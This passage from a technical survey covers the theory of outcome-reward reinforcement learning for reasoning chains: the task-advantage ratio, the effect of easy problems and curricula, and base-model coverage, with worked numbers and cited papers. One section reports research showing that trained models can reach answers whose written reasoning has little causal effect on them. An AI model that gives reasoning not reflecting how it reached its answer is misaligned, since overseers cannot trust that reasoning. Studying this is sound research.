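R = P(success if the model picks the skill at that step) / P(success if it picks another skill there).

Both probabilities are averages over the problems and the model's choices at all other steps, so R depends on the current model as well as the task.

Suppose the model picks a certain skill at step 3 in 20% of its chains. Chains with the skill succeed 60% of the time and chains without it succeed 30% of the time, so the ratio R is 2. Out of 100 chains, 12 succeed with the skill and 24 succeed without it. The skill appears in a third of the successful chains, so training on those chains makes the model more likely to pick it.

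Barzilai and colleagues prove that the expected change in the skill's score, from which the model computes its probability, is exactly

c · P(picked | success) · (1 − P(picked)) · (1 − 1/R),

where c is the step size times a constant of the model. In the example, the three factors after c are 1/3, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.133, which is also the difference between one third and 20%.

The last factor sets the direction of the update, since it is positive if R is above 1 and negative if R is below 1. The middle factor approaches zero as the model comes to pick the skill almost every time, so learning slows down. The first factor is small for skills that rarely appear in successful chains. If the model picked the skill in only one chain in 1,000, with R still at 2, the update would be more than 100 times smaller.

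### A number of updates quadratic in the length

The right skill needs an advantage at every step for training to find the target composition. Barzilai and colleagues assume a margin α > 0 such that the right skill at each step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other skill has a ratio below 1. They assume this for the base model and for every model that picks the right skill at least as often as the base model does at every step.

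Let p₀ be the lowest probability that the base model gives to the right skill at any step, and let q be the smaller of p₀ and ε. With high probability, the model reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε after a number of updates of order

(1 + 1/α) · T² · log(T/q) / q².

Doubling the chain's length roughly quadruples this number, as does halving p₀ when p₀ is already below ε. The proof tracks the odds against the right skill at each step.

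1. The advantage of the right skill makes these odds shrink with every update, provided the batch is large enough to keep sampling noise below the advantage.
2. For the whole chain to be right with probability 1 − ε, each step may err with probability of about ε/T. Close to that level the model is almost sure of the skill, so updates are smaller by a factor of about T.
3. The step size is also proportional to 1/T, so that one unlucky batch cannot undo much progress. This contributes the other factor of T.

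The constants are far too large for practical use. For ten steps, a margin of 1, and ε and p₀ both at 10%, the proof requires about 8.8 million updates. With ten skills and 99% confidence, each update uses about 130 million accepted chains. The batch size also grows like T², so the total number of accepted chains grows like T⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

Neither number includes failed attempts. Suppose the verifier accepts only the target composition, and the base model picks the right skill 10% of the time at each of ten steps. The margin is then unlimited, because no chain succeeds without the right skill at every step, but the first success takes ten billion attempts on average.

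### Unknown parities and recoverable mistakes

The margin can be extremely small. For example, suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. The model goes through the bits in order, keeping a running parity. At each step it has one skill that includes the next bit and another that skips it. Both skills produce the same token when the bit is 0, but the theory requires different skills to produce different tokens, so each token also carries a label for the skill that produced it.

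Since different parities agree on half of all inputs, the right choice at one step helps only if the other n − 1 choices are also right. If the base model picks each skill half the time, those other choices are all right with probability 1/2^(n−1). The chance of success is therefore (1 + 1/2^(n−1))/2 after a right choice and 1/2 after a wrong one, a relative increase of 1/2^(n−1).

The ratio is 1.25 for three bits and 1.002 for ten. For 50 bits it exceeds 1 by only about 2 × 10^(−15), so the bound on the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of bits, n. Barzilai and colleagues attribute this to the known difficulty of learning parities, not to a weakness of their analysis. In the parity task with some example chains, by contrast, the model had already learned the steps, and the ratio for writing a long chain was 2.

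A better base model increases the margin. If the model picked the right skill 90% of the time at every step, the margin for 50 bits would be 0.9^49, or about 0.6%.

In many reasoning tasks, a chain with one mistake is more likely to succeed than a chain with ten. Barzilai and colleagues model this with a factor λ below 1, the chance of recovering from a mistake, and each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by λ. They also assume that a choice at one step does not affect the choices at later steps. A right choice then makes success 1/λ times as likely as a wrong one does, so the margin is (1 − λ)/λ for chains of any length. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces the margin from 1 to about 0.05 and makes the bound on the number of updates ten times higher.

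Successes can still be rare in this setting. If the base model chooses correctly half the time and λ is 0.5, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.75^T, which is about one in 315 for 20 steps and one in 1.8 million for 50. The number of attempts needed for the first update therefore grows exponentially with T, even though the number of updates grows only quadratically.

### Two skills and a poor base model

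With a poor base model, training can move in the wrong direction. Barzilai and colleagues show this with an example in which each chain has two tokens and there are two skills, one that always writes 1 and one that always writes 2. The problem is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The verifier reads both tokens but gives a single verdict.

| Chain | Verdict on problem 1 | Verdict on problem 2 |
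|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 2 | Accept | Reject |
| 1 2 or 2 1 | Reject | Reject |

Always writing 1 succeeds on every problem, and always writing 2 succeeds on half of them. The model's probabilities can depend on the step but not on the problem. Let p be its probability of writing 1 at each step.

- If the first token is 1, the chain succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p.
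- If the first token is 2, the chain succeeds when the second is also 2 and the problem is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2.

The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p) at both the first and second steps. This ratio is above 1 exactly when p is above 1/3. If p starts above 1/3, training raises it, which raises the ratio further, until the model always writes 1. If p starts below 1/3, every update lowers p, and accuracy stalls at 50%. The proof covers any step size in the limit of large batches, and simulations with batches of 256 chains gave the same result.

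Out of 1,000 chains at p = 0.3, the verifier accepts about 90 that read 1 1 and 245 that read 2 2. The model wrote a 1 in 30% of cases, but only 27% of the accepted tokens are 1s. At p = 0.4 the counts are 160 and 180, so the share of 1s rises from 40% to 47%.

Accuracy is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is lowest at p = 1/3, so training improves accuracy whether p starts above or below this threshold. If p starts at 0.2, accuracy rises from 36% to 50%, even as the model becomes less likely to use the chain that always works.

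In the parity task with example chains, the threshold of 1/3 determined what greedy decoding would output, and reinforcement learning could move the model past it. The threshold in the two-skill example is unrelated, and more training only moves the model further from it.

### How the weighting of problems moves the threshold

The value 1/3 depends on how much each problem contributes to training. The proof pools all accepted chains, and few come from problem 2, which is harder. But in the training procedure Barzilai and colleagues describe, the learner retries each problem until it succeeds. Half of the accepted chains would then come from problem 2, and all of those read 1 1. Under that procedure, p would rise from any starting value, and training would not stall.

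*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains how the choice of algorithm changes what training maximises. If u is the success rate on one problem, plain REINFORCE maximises the average of u over all problems. Rejection sampling, which draws chains until one is correct, maximises roughly the average of log u, and GRPO maximises roughly the average of arcsin √u. Both log u and arcsin √u give more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

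The table applies these functions to the two-skill example. Only the 1/3 threshold comes from the papers; the others follow from a short calculation.

| Training method | Function of the success rate u | Starting p that leads to full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE, or pooling all accepted chains | u | Above 1/3 |
| GRPO with very large groups | arcsin √u | Above 1/4 |
| Retrying every problem until it succeeds | log u | Any p above 0 |

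At p = 1%, retrying until a chain solves problem 2 takes 10,000 attempts on average. GRPO with ordinary group sizes may also behave differently from the table, because at p = 30%, a group of 16 chains for problem 2 contains no success 22% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group.

### Negative rewards, exploration and drift

The learner in this theory ignores failed chains. REINFORCE usually penalises them by subtracting the average reward, but doing so here would not change the threshold of 1/3. The gradient of a chain's log-probability averages to zero over chains sampled from the model, so subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the expected update.

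Negative rewards may matter more when few chains are sampled per problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) trained a small transformer to reduce strings to a single symbol with rewrite rules. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, but the researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step. They compared GRPO with training on successful chains only, using four chains per problem for each. Training on successes improved faster at first, then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid steps.

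For a given problem, GRPO raises the probability of a kind of step if it appears in a larger fraction of the successful chains than of the failed ones. Suppose two of four chains succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The step is in 50% of the successes and 100% of the failures, so GRPO lowers its probability. A learner trained only on successful chains would imitate the step along with the rest of the chain that contains it.

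Training on successes initially moves the model in the same direction, on average, as REINFORCE, so Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the later difference to small samples and repeated updates. GRPO also gives hard problems more weight, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of negative rewards.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that successful samples sharpen correct reasoning patterns, while failed samples promote exploration. In the rewriting task, the learner that saw only successes tried plenty of new kinds of steps, but most were invalid, so lack of exploration was not the main problem.

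More exploration would help in the two-skill example. At p = 0.2, the odds of writing 1 are 1 to 4. Sampling at temperature 2 takes the square root of these odds, making them 1 to 2, so the model writes 1 with probability 1/3. Above temperature 2, training on the accepted chains would raise p. On long chains, though, sampling more randomly can also make successes much rarer.

Barzilai and colleagues leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the base model because it would limit how far the model can adapt. The penalty would not prevent the stall, because it pulls p towards its starting value, so a model that starts below 1/3 stays below 1/3. If the model starts above 1/3, a penalty of fixed strength would keep it from reaching full accuracy.

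### Separate steps and fixed skills

The theory gives each skill its own parameter at each step, so an update at one step doesn't affect the choices at other steps. A real transformer uses the same parameters at every step, so learning at one step can help or harm the others.

The choice of skill also cannot depend on the text so far. If the model in the two-skill example could read the problem before choosing, it would learn to write 1 1 on problem 2, since only 1 1 succeeds there. On problem 1 it would settle on whichever of 1 1 and 2 2 it wrote more often at the start. A model with p below 1/2 would therefore reach perfect accuracy but follow the target composition on only half of the problems.

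To justify treating the model's skills as fixed, Barzilai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning mainly selects and sharpens what pre-training has provided. The rewriting experiment suggests that it can do more, because the model learned to merge several rewrites into one valid step, which it had never seen in pre-training. It needed such steps for the harder problems, which were too long to solve one rule at a time within the output limit. On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after GRPO it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

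Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to solve with single steps, always using valid merged steps. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a merged step that training had never required, though that step resembled ones it had practised. It never managed a structurally different simplification on the 11 circuits that allowed one. So the new skills were combinations of old ones or similar to such combinations.

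Other experiments give conflicting results about which stage of training teaches a model to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on single skills did not teach models to combine them, while training on combined tasks did, largely without harming the single skills. This fits the idea that a model has to learn separately how to choose the right sequence. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* studied a programming task with 119 basic operations that the base model could not do at all. Supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, taught the model to combine the operations.

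### Right answers with wrong or unused steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning. They assume that correctly reasoned chains reach the right answer more often than other chains. With large groups, GRPO then gives correctly reasoned chains a positive advantage on average and other chains a negative one, so they conclude that correct reasoning becomes steadily more common.

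The two-skill example satisfies this assumption, but the conclusion does not hold. At p = 0.2, every 1 1 chain succeeds, compared with a third of the others. Out of 1,000 chains, the verifier accepts 40 that start with 1 and 320 that start with 2. The model chooses each step separately, so rewarding 2 2 makes a 1 less likely at each step, and the chain 1 1 becomes rarer even though it never fails. The same happens with GRPO when p is below 1/4.

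Wen and colleagues' experiments give their view more support. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by a language model. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model for all K up to 1,024. When only the answer counts, base models often catch up at large K, partly because some of their incorrect chains still reach the correct answer.

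A model can also reach the right answer without relying on its written steps. If a step has no effect on success, its skills all have a ratio of 1, and the outcome reward does nothing to make the step correct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this in a 3-billion-parameter model they trained on 40 tasks. They cut its chains short at every token and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. On 19 tasks, the chain's effect on the answer shrank during training, and on 18 tasks it was close to zero at the end.

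Another language model was also asked to work out the answer from the chain, once with the question and once without it. If the chain is complete, the two answers should agree. Agreement fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly, without a chain, was about as accurate.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on expert chains before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with low scores, doing this with 64 chains per task raised the final rate of agreement from below 10% to about 65% and made the answers depend much more on the steps. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which generally improved both measures without lowering accuracy. However, neither measure checks that every step is correct.

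Even when a model uses correct steps during training, it may stop using them on unfamiliar problems. The task-advantage ratio is an average over the training problems, so a skill that has an advantage there may not have one on other problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find several inputs for which a given string function produces a given output. On new functions of similar difficulty, the model worked backwards from the output in 85% of its responses and was about 90% accurate.

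On three harder sets of problems, with longer outputs or with functions that change the length of the string, the model worked backwards less than half the time. It often tried one input after another until it reached the token limit, and its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%. Pang and Wang then trained another model on a mixture that included functions with only one possible input for each output, which makes working backwards less of a guess. This model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder problems and solved many more of them. The two models were about equally accurate on problems like those in training, so their rewards on those problems would not have shown which one had learned the more robust strategy.

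## Why easy problems in the training mix matter

Pang and Wang's experiment showed that the choice of training problems affects which strategy a model learns from outcome rewards. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that this choice can also determine whether the model learns any strategy at all, for a task in which the model has to follow a path through a graph.

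### Two chains and a starting point

Each problem describes two separate chains of n vertices. The input lists their edges in any order and then names a starting vertex. The model writes one vertex after another until it writes the last vertex of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that vertex is the end of the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, and the starting vertex is 7. A model that follows the edges writes 1 and then 5, the correct answer. A model that immediately guesses between the two ends, 5 and 4, is right half the time.

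A small transformer can represent parity without a chain, but Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the two-chain task is different. For any fixed number of layers, a one-step answer falls short of full reward by a constant for some chain lengths and starting points. Without intermediate steps, such a transformer can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can. A solver for the two-chain task could also work out the combined effect of a long sequence of shuffles of five objects, which is as hard as any problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The proof assumes, as most researchers believe, that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve all such problems (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). The same limit applies if the transformer can take any fixed number of intermediate steps.

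With unlimited steps, a single layer is enough, and many strategies earn almost full reward. One is to follow the edges forward. Another is to step backward most of the time, forward occasionally, and almost never onto the other chain. This random walk nearly always ends at the right vertex, but on a chain of ten vertices, a walk that steps back 90% of the time takes an average of about 109 million steps to get from the first vertex to the last. Following the edges forward takes nine. The reward depends only on the final vertex, so it is nearly the same for both strategies.

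### With and without problems that start near the end

A problem is easy if its starting vertex is close to the end of its chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the s-simplicity mass of a training distribution as the share of problems that start at most s steps from the end. If the chains have 12 vertices and all 11 possible starting positions are equally common, the 3-simplicity mass is 3/11, or about 27%.

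Their positive theorem assumes that a share c of the problems start within a constant distance s of the end and the rest start more than a·n steps away, for some fraction a between 0 and 1. For example, half of the problems on chains of 100 vertices might start at most three steps from the end and the other half more than 20 steps away. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every vertex, wherever the problem starts. This includes starting points that never appeared in training, although the graph must still have 2n vertices.

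The negative theorem covers training without easy problems, where every problem starts more than a·n steps from the end. The model's outputs then stay within a distance ε of what they were before training until at least time ε²·e^(κn), where κ does not depend on n. Adding 0.69/κ vertices to each chain doubles this minimum time.

Both proofs use the fact that the model treats all vertices alike at the start and continues to do so during training. A few probabilities, such as those of stepping forward, stepping backward and switching chains, then describe its behaviour everywhere. This is why a habit learned near the end of a chain also works far from it. The proofs then separate out long jumps, which change the distance to the end of the chain by at least two. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. Its chance of success is therefore

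(1 − h) · S + h/2,

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and S is the chance of success without any.

Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a long jump. A model that starts two steps from the end avoids long jumps with probability at most 64%, so its success rate can exceed 50% by up to 32 percentage points. If it starts 50 steps away, its success rate can exceed 50% by at most 0.0007 points. Better steps then hardly change the reward, and the task-advantage ratio of a forward step is almost exactly 1. About half of all attempts still earn a reward, but these rewards carry almost no information about the steps.

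Easy problems make the hard ones informative. Once training on short paths has reduced the chance of a long jump to 1% per step, a model that starts 50 steps away can beat guessing by up to 30 points.

The same formula suggests why training favours short solutions when the reward ignores length. Each step backward lengthens the walk, which adds chances for a long jump. Ran-Milo and colleagues call this preference an implicit bias, a tendency of training to produce one solution over others that earn the same reward.

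The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The model has one layer of linear attention, writes only vertices and never repeats the vertex it has just written.
- Before training, it already steps forward more often than backward by a fixed margin, and it switches chains with at least some fixed probability.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in continuous time and changes only the attention weights, which start out symmetric. The other weights are fixed and encode which two vertices each edge connects.

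The claim about short solutions depends on the assumption about the starting model. A model that already followed the slow backward walk would earn almost full reward, and the theorem does not imply that training would speed it up. Ran-Milo and colleagues believe the gap between easy and hard problems in the positive theorem is needed only for the proof.

### Experiments on chains and equations

To test the theory with fewer assumptions, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained single-layer linear transformers with REINFORCE from small random weights. When all starting positions were equally common, accuracy was 100% for chains of four and eight vertices and 99.3% for chains of 12, where the model used direct traversal on 94.2% of test problems.

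Training only on easy problems worked even better here. A model that saw only the last four starting positions on chains of 12 solved every test problem by direct traversal, including those that needed 11 steps. Outputs could have at most one token more than the number of vertices in a chain. If this limit also applied during training, it directly penalised slow strategies, so these runs are weaker evidence than the theorem for a preference that comes from training alone.

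The experiments with language models used systems of 15 equations in shuffled order. Each variable is 0 or 1, and its value is either given or depends on one or two others. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest path of dependencies leading to the variable in question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 800 steps with GRPO, rewarding only the correct answer and the required format. They tested the models on 1,000 problems at the highest difficulty.

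They also used a 100-million-parameter model trained on worked solutions to arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. The test problems had 20 operations, and a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right.

| Model | Trained on the hardest problems only | Trained on a mix that includes the hardest | Trained on a mix without the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
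| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 100-million-parameter model | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

On the task used for Qwen and Llama, a random guess is right half the time, so the models learned almost nothing from training on the hardest problems. They did much better on those problems when the training mix left them out.

A mix also contains more variety, and that variety alone might have helped. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared mixes with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest one. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The smaller model reached 80.2% with a mix of 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations, and 48.2% with a mix of 17 to 20 operations.

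Training on very easy problems alone was enough for the chains but not for the equations. The theory does not explain how difficult the mix must be. In a version of the task where the relevant variables form a single chain, the trained Qwen model usually traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward. Another language model identified this strategy in 98 of 100 correct solutions.

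### Concentrating on the problems a model gets wrong

With a fixed mix, the model keeps training on easy problems after it has mastered them. An autocurriculum avoids this by using the model's own results to choose what it trains on next. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm of this kind called AutoTune. It adapts boosting, a classical method that combines many mediocre predictors into an accurate one.

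1. Train a generator that answers about 75% of the selected problems correctly.
2. Use an outcome verifier to find new problems that the generators so far tend to get wrong.
3. Obtain correct chains for these problems only, and train another generator on them.
4. Repeat this a number of times proportional to log(1/ε), and let all the generators vote on the answer.

Let d be the Natarajan dimension, another extension of the VC dimension to larger vocabularies. Reaching error ε takes on the order of d/ε expert chains without a curriculum, but only on the order of d with AutoTune, up to logarithmic factors. AutoTune still has to test d/ε problems, because a system that errs on 0.1% of problems fails only about once in 1,000 tests. But an expert writes chains only for the problems that AutoTune selects.

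In the reinforcement learning version, a base model replaces the expert. Suppose it writes the right chain with probability at least 1/C on every problem. Sampling on all the problems takes about d·C/ε chains, while AutoTune's version takes about d·C + d/ε. With d = 10, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, AutoTune's version reduces the number of chains from ten million to 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

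These results assume deterministic generators, one of which is always right, a single correct answer per problem and a perfect outcome verifier. Rajaraman and colleagues also allow random generators when an expert supplies the chains, with a weaker guarantee. The reduction in expert chains applies only when accuracy is measured on the final answer. If the whole chain must be right, the number of expert chains needed is again of order d/ε, because the verifier does not detect faulty steps that lead to a correct answer.

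AutoTune shifts training towards hard problems, whereas the two-chain task needs easy ones. They differ because AutoTune assumes that the base model sometimes writes the correct chain for a hard problem, which makes it possible to learn from that problem. But the chance of writing a whole chain correctly can shrink exponentially with its length, so C can be enormous for long problems. If the base model has no realistic chance of writing the correct chain, AutoTune drops the problem.

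### Ordering subtasks from short to long

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies curricula that make such long chains learnable. Its model reads d inputs and, at each step, selects one and combines it with the result so far. To compute the parity of k unknown bits, it must select the right k bits and then stop. The base model assigns equal probability to all permitted choices, so it writes the right chain with probability of order 1/d^(k+1).

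A depth-increasing curriculum first stops the chain after one step and rewards the correct intermediate result, then allows two steps, then three, and so on. A hint-decreasing curriculum instead gives the model most of a correct chain to finish and shortens this hint at each stage. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use this same backward order for their Diligent Learner.

Bu and colleagues prove that direct training with an outcome reward needs at least on the order of d^(2k+2) samples, while either curriculum needs at most on the order of (k + 1)·d², up to logarithmic factors. For eight bits, three of them relevant, these expressions equal about 16.8 million and 256. In a simulation of this case, direct training took 1,600,076 samples and each curriculum took 76.

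A curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training because each right choice changes the chance of success more. In direct training, as in Barzilai and colleagues' parity example, the right first choice helps only if the rest are right too, so it raises the success rate by an amount of order 1/d^(k+1). Detecting a change of size Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. With a curriculum, only one choice is new at each stage, so the change is of order 1/d and d² samples are enough.

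The curricula require either a reward for each intermediate result or correct partial solutions to use as hints. The base model must also already know how to combine two bits, because training changes only which bits it selects. The lower bound for direct training covers a single large gradient step, while the curricula take one step per stage. The bound does not rule out learning with other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination for parity.

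The gains were much smaller with a real language model. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the arithmetic game Countdown, the MATH problems and the planning task Blocksworld. With one attempt per problem, both curricula reached 9.4% on Countdown, compared with 5.2% for ordinary GRPO. On MATH, increasing the depth gave 9.0% and decreasing the hints gave 4.3%, compared with 7.0% for GRPO. Averaged over the three tasks and over 1 to 256 attempts, the two curricula scored 29.0% and 28.5%, compared with 26.9% without a curriculum. Before this training, the model already solved about half of the Countdown and MATH problems within 256 attempts, so direct training was far from the conditions under which the theory predicts it will fail.

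### Finding a good beginning before the rest

The beginning of a response can serve as an easy problem if it earns its own reward. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, assume that the reward has infinitely many levels, each visible only after the model has solved the previous ones. In a proof, for example, the right transformation may become clear only after the model has found the right theorem. Level i contributes an amount proportional to 1/i^γ, where γ > 1.

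The paper's algorithm alternates between an actor that writes responses and a transformer critic that estimates their rewards. In each round, the actor writes partial responses and receives a noisy score for each, based on the average reward over random completions. The critic fits these scores, and the actor then favours the partial responses that the critic rates highly. When the actor is confident about a partial response, it explores one level deeper. Otherwise it stops early and receives a score for the shorter text.

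With γ = 2, exploring H levels takes on the order of H⁵ scores, and the levels beyond H together contribute about 1/H to the reward. The shortfall from the best possible reward therefore shrinks like n^(−1/5), where n is the number of scores. For general γ, the rate is n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)). Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors when the number of problems is fixed and the penalty for drifting from the base model is weak.

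A learner that keeps sampling from the base model rarely reaches the deeper levels, because each level is rarer than the one before by at least a constant factor. For γ = 2, its shortfall shrinks only like 1/log n, however it analyses the data. If we ignore constants and smaller terms, halving the shortfall reached with a million scores takes about 32 million scores with the adaptive algorithm but about 10¹² with fixed sampling.

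The result requires a reward that gives useful scores to partial responses. It also requires the levels to be smooth and nested, and the analysis assumes that the critic finds the best fit and that the actor samples exactly as intended. The paper has no experiments. It compares ways of sampling responses, not problems, because the algorithm cannot choose which problem comes next.

### Mixing compared with ordering

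A fixed mix of easy and hard problems needs no schedule. In the two-chain task, the easy problems provide most of the signal at first, and the hard ones become informative later. The mix only has to contain enough easy problems. The bound on training time is proportional to 1/c, where c is the share of easy problems, so reducing that share from 50% to 5% makes the bound ten times larger.

An ordered curriculum does not waste early samples on problems that teach nothing yet, but someone has to rank the problems and decide when to move on to harder ones. Stopping too early is also a risk, as the failure of very easy equations showed. Bu and colleagues interpret the two-chain result as an instance of their general principle that a series of moderate steps can be much more efficient than one large step. Moving the starting vertex closer to the end is much like giving the first part of the path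 as a hint. The two theorems concern different models and training procedures, however, so their bounds do not show whether mixing or ordering is more efficient.

### When nobody supplies easy problems

A learner can sometimes make easy problems by splitting up hard ones. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies computations that apply the same rule at every step to the current state and the next input. Running parity is an example with two states. Any stretch of such a computation is itself a complete, shorter problem, so computing the parity of 1,000 bits can be split into ten 100-bit problems, each starting from the parity of the preceding bits.

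The learner trains on short blocks and then chains its solutions together. Errors add up across blocks, so the learner uses boosting to make each solution accurate enough.

Suppose the learner can ask an expert for the state at any step. Labelling all T steps takes on the order of d·T answers at a fixed accuracy. Splitting the problem into blocks once reduces this to about d·√T, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a million steps would take 1,000·d answers instead of 1,000,000·d. Rajaraman and colleagues split the blocks repeatedly, which reduces the dependence on T to 2^(O(√log T)), up to smaller factors in the exponent. This grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of T.

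For reinforcement learning, the base model only needs to be able to solve one block. If a verifier can check the state after each block, the model can retry one block at a time instead of the whole problem. The learner can then train on the successful blocks until it no longer needs these checks.

This requires a deterministic rule and a state that contains everything the next step needs. The state may be a block of text instead of a single token, but a transformer that attends to its whole history does not fit the model. The verifier must also be able to check intermediate states, which an ordinary answer key cannot do.

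Some problems have no easier version. Suppose the task is to find a 50-bit password, and the verifier accepts only the complete password. It gives no partial scores or hints, and there are no shorter passwords to practise on. If the base model assigns every password the same probability, even a search that never repeats a guess takes about 2^49 attempts on average. The search can be shorter only if the base model already gives the correct password a higher probability.

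## What the base model must already cover, and whether step rewards lower the cost

Without a curriculum, hints or partial scores, a learner depends on what the base model can already write. If the base model solves a problem with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average to earn its first reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by averaging 1/q over all problems, so a smaller number means better coverage. A model that solves half of its problems with probability 50% and the other half with probability 0.1% has an average accuracy of about 25%, but its average 1/q is 501.

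Coverage usually falls as chains get longer, because errors at single steps compound. The table shows the average number of attempts per correct chain, which is 1/p^T if each of the T steps is correct with probability p.

| Probability of a correct step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10^45 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 10^30 | 10^301 |

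Many tasks are easier than this because several chains lead to the answer, and q is the sum of their probabilities. If a thousand valid chains each have a probability of one in a million, q is 0.1%.

Poor coverage can increase the number of reward queries a learner must make, responses it must generate, or updates a particular algorithm needs. Theorems about one of these quantities can seem to contradict theorems about another.

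### Coverage limits computation, not always data

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count rewards and generated responses separately. In their model, training multiplies the base model's probability of each response y by a factor that depends on its features:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describes the response, ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ is the sum of those numbers weighted by θ, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Training changes only θ, as if all but the last layer of a network were frozen. The best θ determines how much better one response to a problem is than another.

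The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best penalised policy and its probability under the base model. Suppose one answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the base model gives the right answer with probability 0.1%, the best penalised policy gives it with probability 96%, so C is about 957. With these rewards, C cannot exceed e^(1/β), or about 22,000. If the base model's probability of giving the right answer is instead one in a million, the penalty limits even the best policy to giving it only 2% of the time.

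The number of rewards need not depend on C. An earlier algorithm called XPO seeks out informative responses and needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards, however poor the coverage. This is possible because rewards for a modest number of varied responses are enough to learn θ. But nobody has shown that XPO can run in polynomial time.

The learner must also generate a response before it can query that response's reward. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that, in the worst case and with enough features, any algorithm must generate a number of responses proportional to C, up to a cap exponential in 1/β. An algorithm can avoid this only by querying rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses. In their construction, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can find it by sampling the base model, which takes about C attempts, or by trying weights until some θ favours it,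 which takes a number of attempts exponential in d.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards and generates a number of responses proportional to C.

1. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for rewards only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. The number of such pairs has a limit that does not depend on how many responses it samples.
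2. It estimates θ from the rewards, samples further responses, and favours those with a high predicted reward. It ignores predictions that the first stage left uncertain. It then asks for more rewards and improves the estimate.

With d = 10 and both β and the target error at 0.1, the formulas give about 10,000 rewards and 10^10 · C responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Generating that many responses is impractical. If C is ten times larger, the learner must generate ten times as many responses but needs no more rewards.

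Poor coverage also means that SpannerSampling needs more computation even after training. To answer a new question, it samples the base model about C times and selects among the responses. An algorithm could avoid this sampling by exploring and answering only with policies of the form π_θ, but the paper proves that it could not then both use few rewards and run in time polynomial in C.

Exploring token by token can help much more. If the best policy also has a suitable token-by-token form, and the learner can return to any partial response, coverage of single tokens replaces coverage of whole responses. For a chain of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 10% under the base model, this lowers the coverage number from 10^20 to about 10.

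### Why next-token loss is a poor guide to coverage

A developer might hope to judge a base model's coverage from its loss on next-token prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why this can fail. Their coverage profile is the share of chains from the data distribution that the model underrates by a factor of N or more:

Cov_N = P(π_data(y | x)/π_model(y | x) ≥ N).

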